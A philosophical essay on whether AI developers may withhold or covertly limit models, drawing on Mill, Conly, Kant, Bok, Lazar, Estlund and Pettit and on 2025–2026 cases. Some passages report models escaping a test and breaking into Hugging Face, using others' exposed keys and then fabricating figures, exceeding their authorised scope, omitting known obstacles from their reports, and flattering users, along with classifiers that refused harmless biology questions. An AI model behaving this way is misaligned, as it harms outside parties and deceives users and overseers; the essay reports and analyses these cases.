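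Attackers can also shorten the head start through distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. The copy need not have the original's safeguards. The hidden reasoning that a model generates before it answers is especially valuable for this. In OpenAI's own tests, simulated attackers recovered that reasoning 54.0 per cent of the time from GPT‑6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time from GPT‑6.2 Astra. If these results are roughly right, a developer that sells a limited version of a model can expose part of what it intends to hold back unless it also protects the reasoning.

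A model can harm outsiders even when only its developer's staff are running it. In July 2026, versions of GPT‑5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. Both were running without guardrails, and the public had access to neither version. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model, according to Fortune (2026).

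A developer that withholds a model from customers to protect third parties has to restrict its own use for the same reason. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, applies this principle at its most serious level, Critical. Once a model under development reaches that threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards even if it never plans to release the model. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, it paused internal work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. If a company uses a model freely in-house while calling it too dangerous for everyone else, outsiders have reason to doubt that it is worried about third parties at all.

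### When any one developer can release

Holding a model back protects strangers only as long as nobody else releases a similar one. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, explain why somebody probably will. They imagine several people who can each take a step that would affect everyone. All care only about the common good, and each decides for himself whether the step is worthwhile. The step then happens more often than it should, because whoever most overestimates its value takes it even if the others disagree. Schubert (2022), in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example.

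Suppose five developers have equally powerful models, and releasing one would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Each developer estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and releases its model if the estimate is above zero. Any one developer makes that mistake about 16 per cent of the time. Using the earlier formula for the chance of an outbreak, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that at least one of the five releases is about 58 per cent. With ten developers it is about 82 per cent. The risk is this high even though no developer in the example is greedy or careless. Real companies also earn money by releasing models, so their errors are probably biased towards release.

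If one of the five developers resolves never to release such a model, the chance that at least one of them does falls only from 58 per cent to 50. That developer can't claim to have prevented the release, because the other four remain free to go ahead. Its customers bear the whole restriction, while strangers get little protection. Holding back may still be worthwhile, since it can delay the harm and give defenders time to prepare.

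A developer would achieve far more by telling the others what it knows. If the five shared their estimates and acted on the average, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 1 per cent, or to about 3 per cent if they voted and followed the majority. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the published version of the paper, proposes a principle that discourages people from acting alone. Schubert lists group decisions, deliberation and deference to others as remedies. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) compares the problem to the "winner's curse", in which whoever wins an auction may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less. A developer that is alone in wanting to release should likewise wonder what the others have noticed.

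This gives a cautious developer a reason, unrelated to courtesy to customers, to publish its evidence. A rival might revise its estimate after reading Fenn's router tests, but none would after reading Marlow's two sentences.

The unilateralist's curse applies to vetoes too, so it doesn't show that caution is usually right. If any one of the five could block a release that would do good, the most pessimistic would decide for everyone, and good releases would fail for the same mathematical reason. A developer with no rivals has such a veto, because its refusal is final until someone catches up. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also objects to the principle of conformity on historical grounds, citing the original paper's concession that past experience does not clearly support it. That is a serious weakness in a general rule, but the principle still deserves more weight for open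 weights, which nobody can recall, than for most decisions.

### GPT‑6.1 Astra and the unfit product

A developer can have good reason to hold a model back even if no attacker would ever use it. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT‑6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had launched that month. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done. GPT‑6.1 Astra was less prone than earlier models to "laziness", where a model gives up when a task becomes difficult, but Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope.

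ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes another case at OpenAI, in which a user asked a model for some earnings figures. The model searched for access keys that other people had left exposed and used them without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up and presented them as real. OpenAI warned that its six reports describe single incidents and don't show how often such things happen.

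Jain's statement gave the reason for shelving GPT‑6.1 Astra but no test results. Much of the remaining detail comes from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites the Journal for the finding that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* cites the same report for the planned October launch, and adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. OpenAI had recently described GPT‑6 Astra as better than GPT‑5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so the update undid some of that progress, though outsiders could not tell how much.

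OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's process for such decisions. OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research. When staff begin to use a model, the company tests its alignment (whether it behaves as people intend) and monitors it closely. For release to customers, OpenAI adds protection against large-scale misuse and misbehaviour. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that OpenAI also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI accepts that this slows releases. A safety case requires the developer to show that the model behaves well, so doubt counts against release. That seems reasonable for a product about to be sold to millions of people, but it would let a developer hold back nearly any model if nobody outside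 the company could see how it judged the case.

The decision protected customers who would have relied on false reports, and outsiders whose systems the model might have entered without permission. It also protected OpenAI, which was still answering for the break-in at Hugging Face. None of these reasons depends on a low opinion of customers, since an agent that misreports its work is a bad product even for experts. OpenAI was therefore not acting paternalistically on Quong's definition. People who want adults to decide for themselves can also accept the decision, because hardly any customers had chosen to buy an agent that would mislead them.

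Some customers might have wanted the model anyway. A software engineer could say that she runs agents on a spare machine, checks every log, and would accept some overreach from a model that finishes the job. Companies often sell unfinished software with a warning, but a warning helps only if the buyer can spot the fault when it occurs, and most users learn what an agent did mainly from its own report. The engineer also cannot consent on behalf of the owner of a server that the agent enters. These reasons justify OpenAI's refusal of a general release, but they are less convincing against a small trial for engineers who can check the logs and keep the agent off the internet.

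OpenAI released GPT‑6.2 Astra seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had scrapped the earlier update to establish stronger safeguards. Customers had GPT‑6 Astra in the meantime, so the delay did them little harm. However, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a finding from OpenAI's system card that both new models were more likely than GPT‑6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. An omission may be milder than a false report, but it is the same kind of fault that led OpenAI to shelve GPT‑6.1 Astra. Outsiders would need the rates of such faults for all three versions of Astra to tell whether GPT‑6.2 Astra met OpenAI's earlier standard or OpenAI lowered the standard.

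### Conly and the soft paternalists

The philosopher Sarah Conly openly defends coercive paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013), without relying on harm to third parties or defects in products. She starts from psychological research showing that people predictably give too little weight to the future and underestimate their own risk of misfortune, often even when they have the facts. A smoker may know the statistics and want to live to ninety, but still light a cigarette every morning. In Conly's view, a cigarette ban helps him get the long life he wants.

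She would allow such a law only if what it prevents goes against people's own long-term aims, the law works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and no more efficient measure is available.

If people keep making the same mistake after learning the risks, a soft paternalist must let them, but Conly counts this as further evidence for the restriction. She also denies that the restriction insults anyone, because everyone, including lawmakers, reasons badly in these ways.

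If so, a developer's managers reason badly too, and they make money from the product they are judging. Conly can reply that they decide calmly, with data on millions of people, while the user decides late at night with the chatbot open. That is a fair answer about bias, but it doesn't address the managers' financial interest. People's aims also differ more with chatbots than with smoking. Nearly every smoker wants to avoid lung cancer, but one person who talks to a chatbot every evening may be neglecting friends he wants to keep, while another is housebound and has found the best company she can get. A single rule for both would meet Conly's first condition only for him.

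Soft paternalists need only claim that a developer may step in when a user hasn't fully chosen what he is doing. That is true of someone in a manic episode, and perhaps of someone who keeps trying to give up a chatbot and can't. Stepping in is then like seizing the man at Mill's unsafe bridge. The developer could make the chatbot stop agreeing with a delusion, suggest a break or give the number of a crisis line, and let the user carry on once the crisis has passed. But distress alone doesn't make an adult incompetent. A grieving widow may know exactly why she wants to talk to a machine. The argument supports brief and narrow measures, and the developer needs some way to tell the widow from the man in the manic episode.

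### GPT‑4o and emotional reliance

OpenAI faced this problem with GPT‑4o, which many ChatGPT users loved for its warmth. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model days after releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company later acknowledged that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. On 7 August 2025, it launched GPT‑5 and removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

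The removal in August was hardly paternalistic, since OpenAI presented GPT‑5 as a better and simpler replacement. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted on 10 August that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake. In the same post he promised to "treat adult users like adults", which he said would sometimes include pushing back on users to make sure they were getting what they really wanted. That qualification fits Conly's view, but a strict opponent of paternalism would say that it cancels the promise.

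In September OpenAI began moving conversations that showed signs of distress to a different model from the one the user had chosen. It had announced the general plan earlier that month. Paying customers noticed that another model was answering some of their messages to GPT‑4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the switch applied one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the model if asked. But a user who doesn't know that a switch has happened has no reason to ask.

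OpenAI's switch was paternalistic because it overrode a choice that adults had made and paid for, and did so for their own sake. A soft paternalist can defend the switch where the user really was in crisis. But users complained that it also happened during ordinary emotional conversations, and the defence doesn't apply to those users.

In figures published on 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The same share had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15 per cent came to roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI also asked clinicians to compare answers in difficult conversations. They found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers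 from an updated GPT‑5 than from GPT‑4o, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

These figures describe many people in trouble, but they don't show that GPT‑4o caused it. They cover ChatGPT as a whole, and people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis. The clinicians judged the answers, not what happened to users afterwards. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, published in March 2025. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how much to use it, so the loneliness may have come first.

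On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. This figure understates the demand, because only paying customers could choose GPT‑4o. Even 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users could still be several hundred thousand people, and many of them protested under the slogan #keep4o. A company may still stop running a product that few people use. OpenAI also had a legal motive, since families were suing it over deaths they blamed on the chatbot.

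Without those other reasons, the data on emotional reliance would not have justified retiring GPT‑4o. The data supported better answers for people in crisis, clear warnings, and perhaps a switch that users could see and turn off. OpenAI could have taken all of these measures and still kept GPT‑4o available to the adults who had read the warnings and wanted it.

OpenAI's handling of erotica also tested Altman's promise. In October 2025 he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that verified adults would be able to get erotica from December. By March 2026 the company had halted this "adult mode" indefinitely. According to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), which relies on the Financial Times, OpenAI wanted to do long-term research on how intimate chats affect users and society, because hard data were lacking.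 Newser also calls the project another "side quest" that the company had shelved, so OpenAI may have had business reasons too.

If OpenAI was concerned for the users themselves, the lack of data is an odd reason to refuse them. An adult who asks for such a chatbot and accepts that nobody yet knows what it will do to him knows as much about its effects as OpenAI does, so a soft paternalist would have to let him have it. Conly could refuse him only with evidence that the chatbot would work against his own aims, and OpenAI was still looking for that evidence.

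## The view that a restriction must be justified to those it binds

According to a long-standing view in political philosophy, anyone who restricts other people owes them public justification, meaning reasons and evidence that they can examine and dispute. Someone who accepts that a developer may hold back a dangerous model can therefore still object to how it does so. Marlow and Fenn might both be right about their models, but only Fenn has given the public anything to examine. On this view, Marlow's silence is wrong even if its decision is good.

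### The publicity requirement

Immanuel Kant proposed a test of this kind in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if it rests on a principle the actor could not make public. Kant thought that a principle must threaten everyone if it works only in secret or would turn everyone against it once it became public. A lender fails the test if it secretly charges more to borrowers who seem unlikely to read the contract, because the scheme would collapse once those borrowers learned of it.

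Kant saw that a principle can pass the publicity test and still be unjust, because someone with overwhelming power can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway. If Marlow had the only model of its kind, for example, it could say openly that it didn't care what the public thought.

The American philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that a state uses its power properly only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse, despite their differences in religion and philosophy. A government that banned a chatbot for contradicting one church's teaching would be giving other citizens a reason they had no cause to accept, even if it stated that reason publicly. People of any faith can accept danger to hospital patients as a reason for a ban. But Rawls was writing about a society's basic political institutions, and he doesn't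 say what a software company owes its customers.

Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978) is easier to apply to a company, because it discusses doctors, parents and officials who deceive people, often for their own good. Bok asks whether the liar could defend the lie to a reasonable public that includes the people he means to deceive. Consulting his conscience or a few colleagues isn't enough, because liars tend to exaggerate the good a lie will do and overlook the damage to trust. Consulting a company's internal safety committee is inadequate for the same reason, however conscientious its members are.

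### Whether companies owe an explanation

The philosopher Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, explains why secrecy would be objectionable even if every secret decision were a good one. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. He holds that those who govern with it must have the right to do so, and must use it for good ends and under proper rules. His publicity requirement is that reasonably competent members of the community can find out whether the rules are proper and whether those in charge have that right.

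Lazar imagines a state that decides everything wisely, but whose citizens cannot discover how it decides or who authorised it. They can't hold an official to the rules, because they can't tell when he breaks them. They can't properly authorise him either, since authorisation resembles consent, and consent means little when people don't know what they are consenting to. Lazar also thinks that people do not have equal standing if they cannot tell whether others are treating them as equals.

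Lazar gives the example of a town that picks 100 litter constables by a secret lottery and keeps no record. A constable who orders a passer-by to pick up a wrapper can't show that he is a constable, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority. This is convincing, but it mostly supports a duty to show who is in charge, since a constable with a valid badge might still have no good reason for the order.

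Rawls, as Lazar reads him, requires only that a coercive act be justifiable. But a company can often find a justification afterwards for something it did for other reasons. Lazar wants an explanation of how the decision was actually made. If Marlow's managers had acted because they were worried about the electricity bill, a good paper on router security a year later wouldn't satisfy him.

One objection is that people care more about whether a decision is good than whether it is explained to them. A patient would rather take a drug that works for unknown reasons than a worse one that her doctor understands. Lazar answers that trials can measure how well the drug works, and that patients usually have reason to trust their doctors, who want them to recover. A customer has much less reason to trust a company's decision to restrict a model, particularly if the company profits from the restriction.

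Lazar applies his argument to private companies as well as states. He defines governing as setting, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works, and he includes an AI developer's decisions about which requests its model will refuse. Lazar thinks customers' agreement to the developer's terms of service matters only if they had a reasonable alternative, and one customer cannot agree to burdens that fall on somebody else.

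This argument could still demand too much justification for minor decisions. A bakery that stops making rye bread doesn't owe the neighbourhood an inquiry. Lazar's standards allow for such cases because they are less demanding when little is at stake. A developer that drops a recipe chatbot might owe its users a one-sentence explanation. A developer owes far more if thousands of engineers depend on its model, no rival's is as good, and it decides which of them may use the model for research. No precise line separates these cases, which would be awkward for a law but is common in morality.

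*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026), a proposal for how law should treat AI systems that exercise power, places the same duty on AI companies but doesn't require a separate account of every answer. A company can publish stable principles about what its model will and won't do, write a short letter when a decision has serious consequences, and give people a way to have the decision reviewed. Lazar likewise wants explanations to be available when the community calls for them.

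Someone who rejects Lazar's claim that companies govern can still accept Bok's objection to deceiving customers. A bakery that stops making rye bread doesn't have to explain why, but it must not sell wheat bread as rye.

### What disclosed evidence changes

Suppose Marlow later publishes a full report on its tests but still keeps the model to itself. Its customers can do no more with the model than before. However, Marlow has now treated them as people who can follow an argument and might find a flaw in it. This partly answers Quong, who objects to paternalism because it implies a low opinion of people's judgement, but only if Marlow is willing to change its mind, since publishing the report and then ignoring every reply would merely be more polite.

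Readers can also find mistakes. Perhaps Marlow's testers left the factory passwords on the routers, though most owners change them. A router engineer could spot this in an hour from a description of the tests, but not from Marlow's original two sentences. Marlow should welcome the correction if it wants to know whether the model is dangerous.

The report may also expose the company's self-interest. If it shows almost no marginal risk, readers will ask what else the company gains by keeping the model in-house, though the figures alone can't prove a motive.

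Some people may decide they agree with Marlow. A hospital that reads the report might be glad that the model is unavailable, even though its own technicians could have used it. The hospital would then have consented, which it could not have done meaningfully without knowing about the danger, but its consent would not cover the hobbyist next door.

Sometimes the evidence removes the need for a restriction. If the tests show that the model damages only the user's own network, and only when one particular setting is on, Marlow can print a warning and sell the model. This helps customers more than any other effect of disclosure, because they get to use the model. If the model also puts strangers' routers at risk, a warning to users does not protect those strangers.

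### How far a sceptic should move

A sceptic thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. The company then announces that it is. From what she knows of the company, she thinks it makes such announcements 90 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 45 per cent of the time when it isn't, because alarming announcements also attract publicity.

Of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would be dangerous and 800 would not. The company would announce danger for 180 of the dangerous models and 360 of the others. Only 180 of its 540 announcements would be true, so the sceptic should now give the claim a probability of 33 per cent.

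An independent laboratory then runs a test that is positive for 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones. Of the 540 models that the company called dangerous, 180 are dangerous and 360 are harmless, so the test is positive for 144 dangerous models and 36 harmless ones. A positive result therefore raises her belief to 80 per cent, because 144 of the 180 models that test positive are dangerous.

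Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line. Her odds at the start are 1 to 4. The announcement multiplies them by 0.90/0.45, which is 2, and the test multiplies them by 0.80/0.10, which is 8:

1/4 × 2 × 8 = 4, or odds of 4 to 1.

The test changes her view much more than the announcement does because harmless models seldom fail the test, but the company often calls them dangerous. If the company called every model dangerous, its announcement wouldn't change her view at all. The calculation also assumes that the laboratory's mistakes are independent of the company's. If the company chose the laboratory and told it what to look for, she should multiply by less than 8.

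The result could also have gone against the company. A negative test would have left 36 dangerous models and 324 harmless ones, and her belief would have fallen from 20 per cent to 10. A company that lets outsiders test its claim takes a risk, and readers can reasonably give it some credit for that.

But someone who starts at 1 per cent reaches only about 14 per cent on the same evidence, without any error in reasoning. Another reader may put the danger at 80 per cent and still think the restriction's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Neither can use the model. The evidence may have given them good reasons to accept the restriction, but it hasn't persuaded them to, and the restriction binds them as firmly as it binds people who never read the report. If the danger is to strangers, Mill's harm principle may justify binding them because of that danger, whether or not they accept the restriction.

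### Persuasion and selected evidence

George Tsai argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that giving people reasons can pre-empt their own thinking. This objection might seem to count against published evidence too. Suppose a woman announces her engagement and a friend hands her a folder of divorce statistics. Even if every figure is correct, he has assumed that she hasn't thought about the matter, and has done some thinking for her that she would have preferred to do herself.

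Tsai doesn't object to all persuasion, and his complaint is much weaker against a published report than against a chatbot that lectures its users. A customer can't find out for herself how many routers an unreleased model can break into, so a developer that tells her gives her information and leaves the reasoning to her. She can read the report when she likes, or never. The engaged woman can go ahead with the wedding whatever her friend believes, but the customer can't override the developer's restriction. Once the developer has imposed it, withholding its reasons would hardly show her more respect.

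A more practical worry is that a company can choose its evidence to persuade. Suppose it commissions five separate tests, each as accurate as the sceptic's, and publishes one positive result if it gets any. A harmless model produces at least one false alarm about 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), and a dangerous model almost always produces at least one positive. The published result should therefore multiply the sceptic's odds that the model is dangerous by about 2.4, which raises her belief from 33 per cent to 55. If she knew that the other four tests were negative, her belief would drop to about 1 per cent. So a single positive result, honestly obtained and accurately reported, could justify a belief of 80, 55 or 1 per cent, depending on what the company left out.

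This is a reason to trust partial evidence less, but it does not excuse a company for publishing nothing. The company can name its tests before running them and report every result, or let an independent evaluator choose the tests and publish the results. Readers can also look for statements that weaken the company's case.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on possible biological misuse of its Claude models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity and described five in detail. It admitted it couldn't be certain whether the people involved, who were working scientists, intended any harm. This makes the report more believable, since a company that only wanted to frighten people could have left it out. But Anthropic didn't identify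 the institutions or countries involved, so outsiders can do little to check whether the five cases were typical, or dangerous at all.

### Fable 5 and the hidden limits

Anthropic had tested the publicity requirement more directly on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, the first model available to everyone from a class it had earlier limited to about 50 organisations. Anthropic said in its launch post that classifiers would send requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that it would tell users whenever this happened.

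The 319-page system card described another limit that the launch post left out. It covered requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train the largest models. Fable would still answer these requests, but less well. The card originally said that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", as thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. *Behold Mythos!* lists the methods, which included changing the user's prompt and steering the model's internal workings as it ran.

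Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised two days after the launch, still gives the same reason for the restriction. The company feared that Fable would speed up other developers whose systems were as risky as its own but lacked comparable safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so the classifiers enforced an existing rule. The limit wasn't paternalistic, whatever its other faults, because Anthropic wasn't claiming to protect the engineers from themselves.

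The protest began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, who called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as hype to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who had warned in 2023 about companies keeping the best models for themselves, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Futurism reported that Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect said Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research.

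Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make the limits visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation for hiding the limits at first. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and building a robust one takes time. The company could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, catching few innocent requests, and release the model sooner.

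Hiding the limit therefore benefited some users. Anthropic warned that users might see more mistaken blocks after the change. It estimated that the hidden version would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, but that figure is an average over everyone who uses Fable, most of whom never ask how to train a large model. The people who do would have met the limit far more often.

Even an engineer whose requests never triggered the limit would have had to worry about it. If Fable gave her a poor design, she couldn't tell whether the problem was hard, the model was bad at it, or Anthropic had interfered. She might spend a week building the design before finding out it didn't work. Researchers who measure what models can do had a similar problem. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, some of them expected a model's abilities to become harder to evaluate or trust.

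Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the policy, though. Critics learned of the limit from the company's own system card and got it changed within two days, whereas GPT‑4o users in 2025 had to notice for themselves that another model was answering some of their messages. But Anthropic hid each use of the policy, which matters separately because an engineer can't correct for a bad answer unless she knows which answer is bad.

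People sometimes accept a policy whose individual uses are secret. Drivers know that police patrol in unmarked cars, and they find out when one stops them. Patients in a drug trial agree in advance to take a pill that may be a placebo, and they can usually learn the truth when the trial ends. Fable's users would have had no such notice at any point, and few of them can have read a paragraph deep in a 319-page document. It is hard to imagine many engineers agreeing to pay for advice that Anthropic had deliberately made worse and passed off as Fable's normal work. The hidden limit therefore fails Bok's test, even if Anthropic had every right to refuse the help openly.

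Many of the critics also disliked the restriction itself. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues instead that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from developing frontier models with Fable, even if its motives were partly competitive, and that its only serious mistake was hiding the restriction.

The evidence in the system card is consistent with either opinion. Anthropic reports that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, and that it had seen no sustained doubling in its pace of AI progress due to AI. A tool can speed up a rival without replacing the rival's staff, so these findings don't contradict the reason for the limit. But they don't show how much Fable would help a less careful developer, and a reader who suspects that Anthropic was protecting its lead will find little in them to change that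 view.

### The visible limits on biology

The limits on biology were much broader, and Anthropic disclosed them from the start, saying that Fable would hand most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. According to Mint, one user posted a picture of Fable refusing the request "Tell me about mitochondria". Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher, found that it wouldn't answer anything he asked, even "hello", and suspected that the biology in his chat history was the cause. Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended the model for everyone, following a US government directive recorded in Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The biology limits were still there when the model came back.

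Anthropic said it went beyond its older, narrower block on questions about biological weapons because it was worried about well-resourced people seeking help with very risky research, and because models had become better at real scientific tasks. As evidence, it reported that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable without some of the safeguards, had beaten specialised programs at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful in gene therapy, but someone could also use it to design a dangerous virus.

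In a more striking exercise described in the system card, six teams had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Three teams included plant disease specialists, and three had only general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 72.5 working days on average.

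Six teams are very few, and their task was to protect plants rather than to make a weapon. Anthropic also published results that weakened its case, including the model's arithmetic errors and poor performance at coming up with new ideas. It concluded that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for helping to create new biological weapons, though it found this much less clear than for earlier models.

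A reader can see in this a serious reason to restrict advanced work on viruses, but no reason to restrict a question about mitochondria. Anthropic didn't claim otherwise. It blocked so much because a crude classifier was quicker to build than a precise one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, from August, explains that starting with a very broad classifier let it give users access to Fable while it kept working on the problem.

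Most users got Fable in June because biologists put up with a filter that Anthropic knew was too broad. This justifies the filter better than a biologist may think, since her requests could still go to Opus 4.8 and delaying Fable for everyone would have given her nothing more. It would be a poor justification if Anthropic had then left the filter alone, because a company in a hurry has little incentive to fix a filter once most of its customers are happy.

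Outsiders could put some pressure on Anthropic because the blocks were visible. In an unreviewed test, seconds0 counted 43 blocks on 120 harmless exam questions, which would have been harder to do if Fable had simply given worse answers. Over the summer, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports that questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced an access programme for biology in September. Anthropic had promised at the launch to narrow the blocks, so the complaints may only have made it act sooner.

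None of this fully answers Unutmaz, who told the Journal that it was "a nightmare scenario" for one company to decide which questions people may ask and what counts as a security issue. Anthropic could satisfy some of his colleagues with a more accurate classifier and better evidence, but he also objected to Anthropic being the one to decide.

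## The objection that being right does not give a right to decide

Unutmaz objected to one company deciding which questions people may ask, and he could still object if Anthropic never made a mistake. Suppose Fenn has been right about every model it ever tested and has published all its results. A router engineer could agree with all of them and still ask who put Fenn in charge. The philosophers David Estlund and Philip Pettit would both think this a fair question, for different reasons. Joseph Raz thought that a good enough record largely answers it.

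### Estlund on experts and bosses

*Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007) defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. A government with authority can create a duty to do something just by telling people to do it. Estlund calls its commands legitimate when the process that produced them makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them.

Estlund argues that neither authority nor legitimacy comes simply from knowing best. He calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and answers it with the question "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A patient has good reason to listen to a surgeon, but the surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

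An expert could answer that whoever knows best is entitled to rule. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund applies this rule to religion. Catholics would have a right to govern everyone else if Catholicism were true, and if they were powerful enough, nobody else would have to agree that it was. He proposes instead that expertise can justify authority only if the claim to it is acceptable from a wide range of reasonable viewpoints. He excludes crazy and vicious viewpoints but includes many mistaken ones. A biologist's objection that Anthropic exaggerates the danger of her work would therefore carry weight even if she were wrong.

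The economist Bryan Caplan replied, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's defence of democracy was circular. But Estlund doesn't rely on numbers alone. If all that mattered were giving everyone an equal chance to affect the result, a coin toss would be as good as an election and much cheaper. His model is a jury trial, where a proper verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because testimony and cross-examination make trials fairly good at finding the guilty. A private person who correctly concludes that an acquitted man is guilty still may not imprison him.

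Evidence therefore matters a great deal to Estlund, but as an input to a procedure. Fenn, with its 31 routers out of 40, is like an excellent witness whom a court would be foolish to ignore but who can't also deliver the verdict.

His doubts about experts are less convincing on purely technical points, since few reasonable people would deny that a competent laboratory can count routers. But a release decision also requires weighing danger to strangers against lost research, and the laboratory has no special skill in that. Fabienne Peter's *Political Authority and Expertise* makes the related point that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has robust enough expertise.

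### Pettit's kindly master

Pettit objects to some kinds of power even when nobody uses them badly. In *Republicanism* (1997), he says that one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to consider the other's interests and opinions. A slave with a kind master may go years without an unwelcome order, but he is still unfree because everything he does depends on the master staying kind. Pettit later illustrated this with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald dotes on his wife, Nora, and forbids her macaroons for the sake of her teeth. Going without macaroons is a small loss, but the law and customs of the time would have backed Torvald whatever else he forbade.

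On this view, power over people is not dominating if they can effectively contest it. To do so, they need grounds for challenging a decision, a channel for making the challenge, and a forum that will hear it fairly. Publishing evidence supplies only the grounds. If Fenn's customers can read its tests but can appeal only to Fenn, they still depend on its goodwill. A right to appeal without evidence is little better, because customers who aren't given reasons for a decision have no grounds for challenging it.

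Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two philosophers who have criticised Pettit, think a person's freedom depends on how likely interference is. A master who will almost certainly never interfere leaves the slave free to do nearly anything. That seems right as a count of the slave's options, but a man who has to keep his master in a good mood lives differently from one who has no master to please. A company that depends on a model may have to keep its developer in a good mood too.

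### Raz's service account

Raz held in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authorities exist to serve the people under them. An authority is justified over someone if he would act better on the reasons he already has by following its directives than by deciding for himself.

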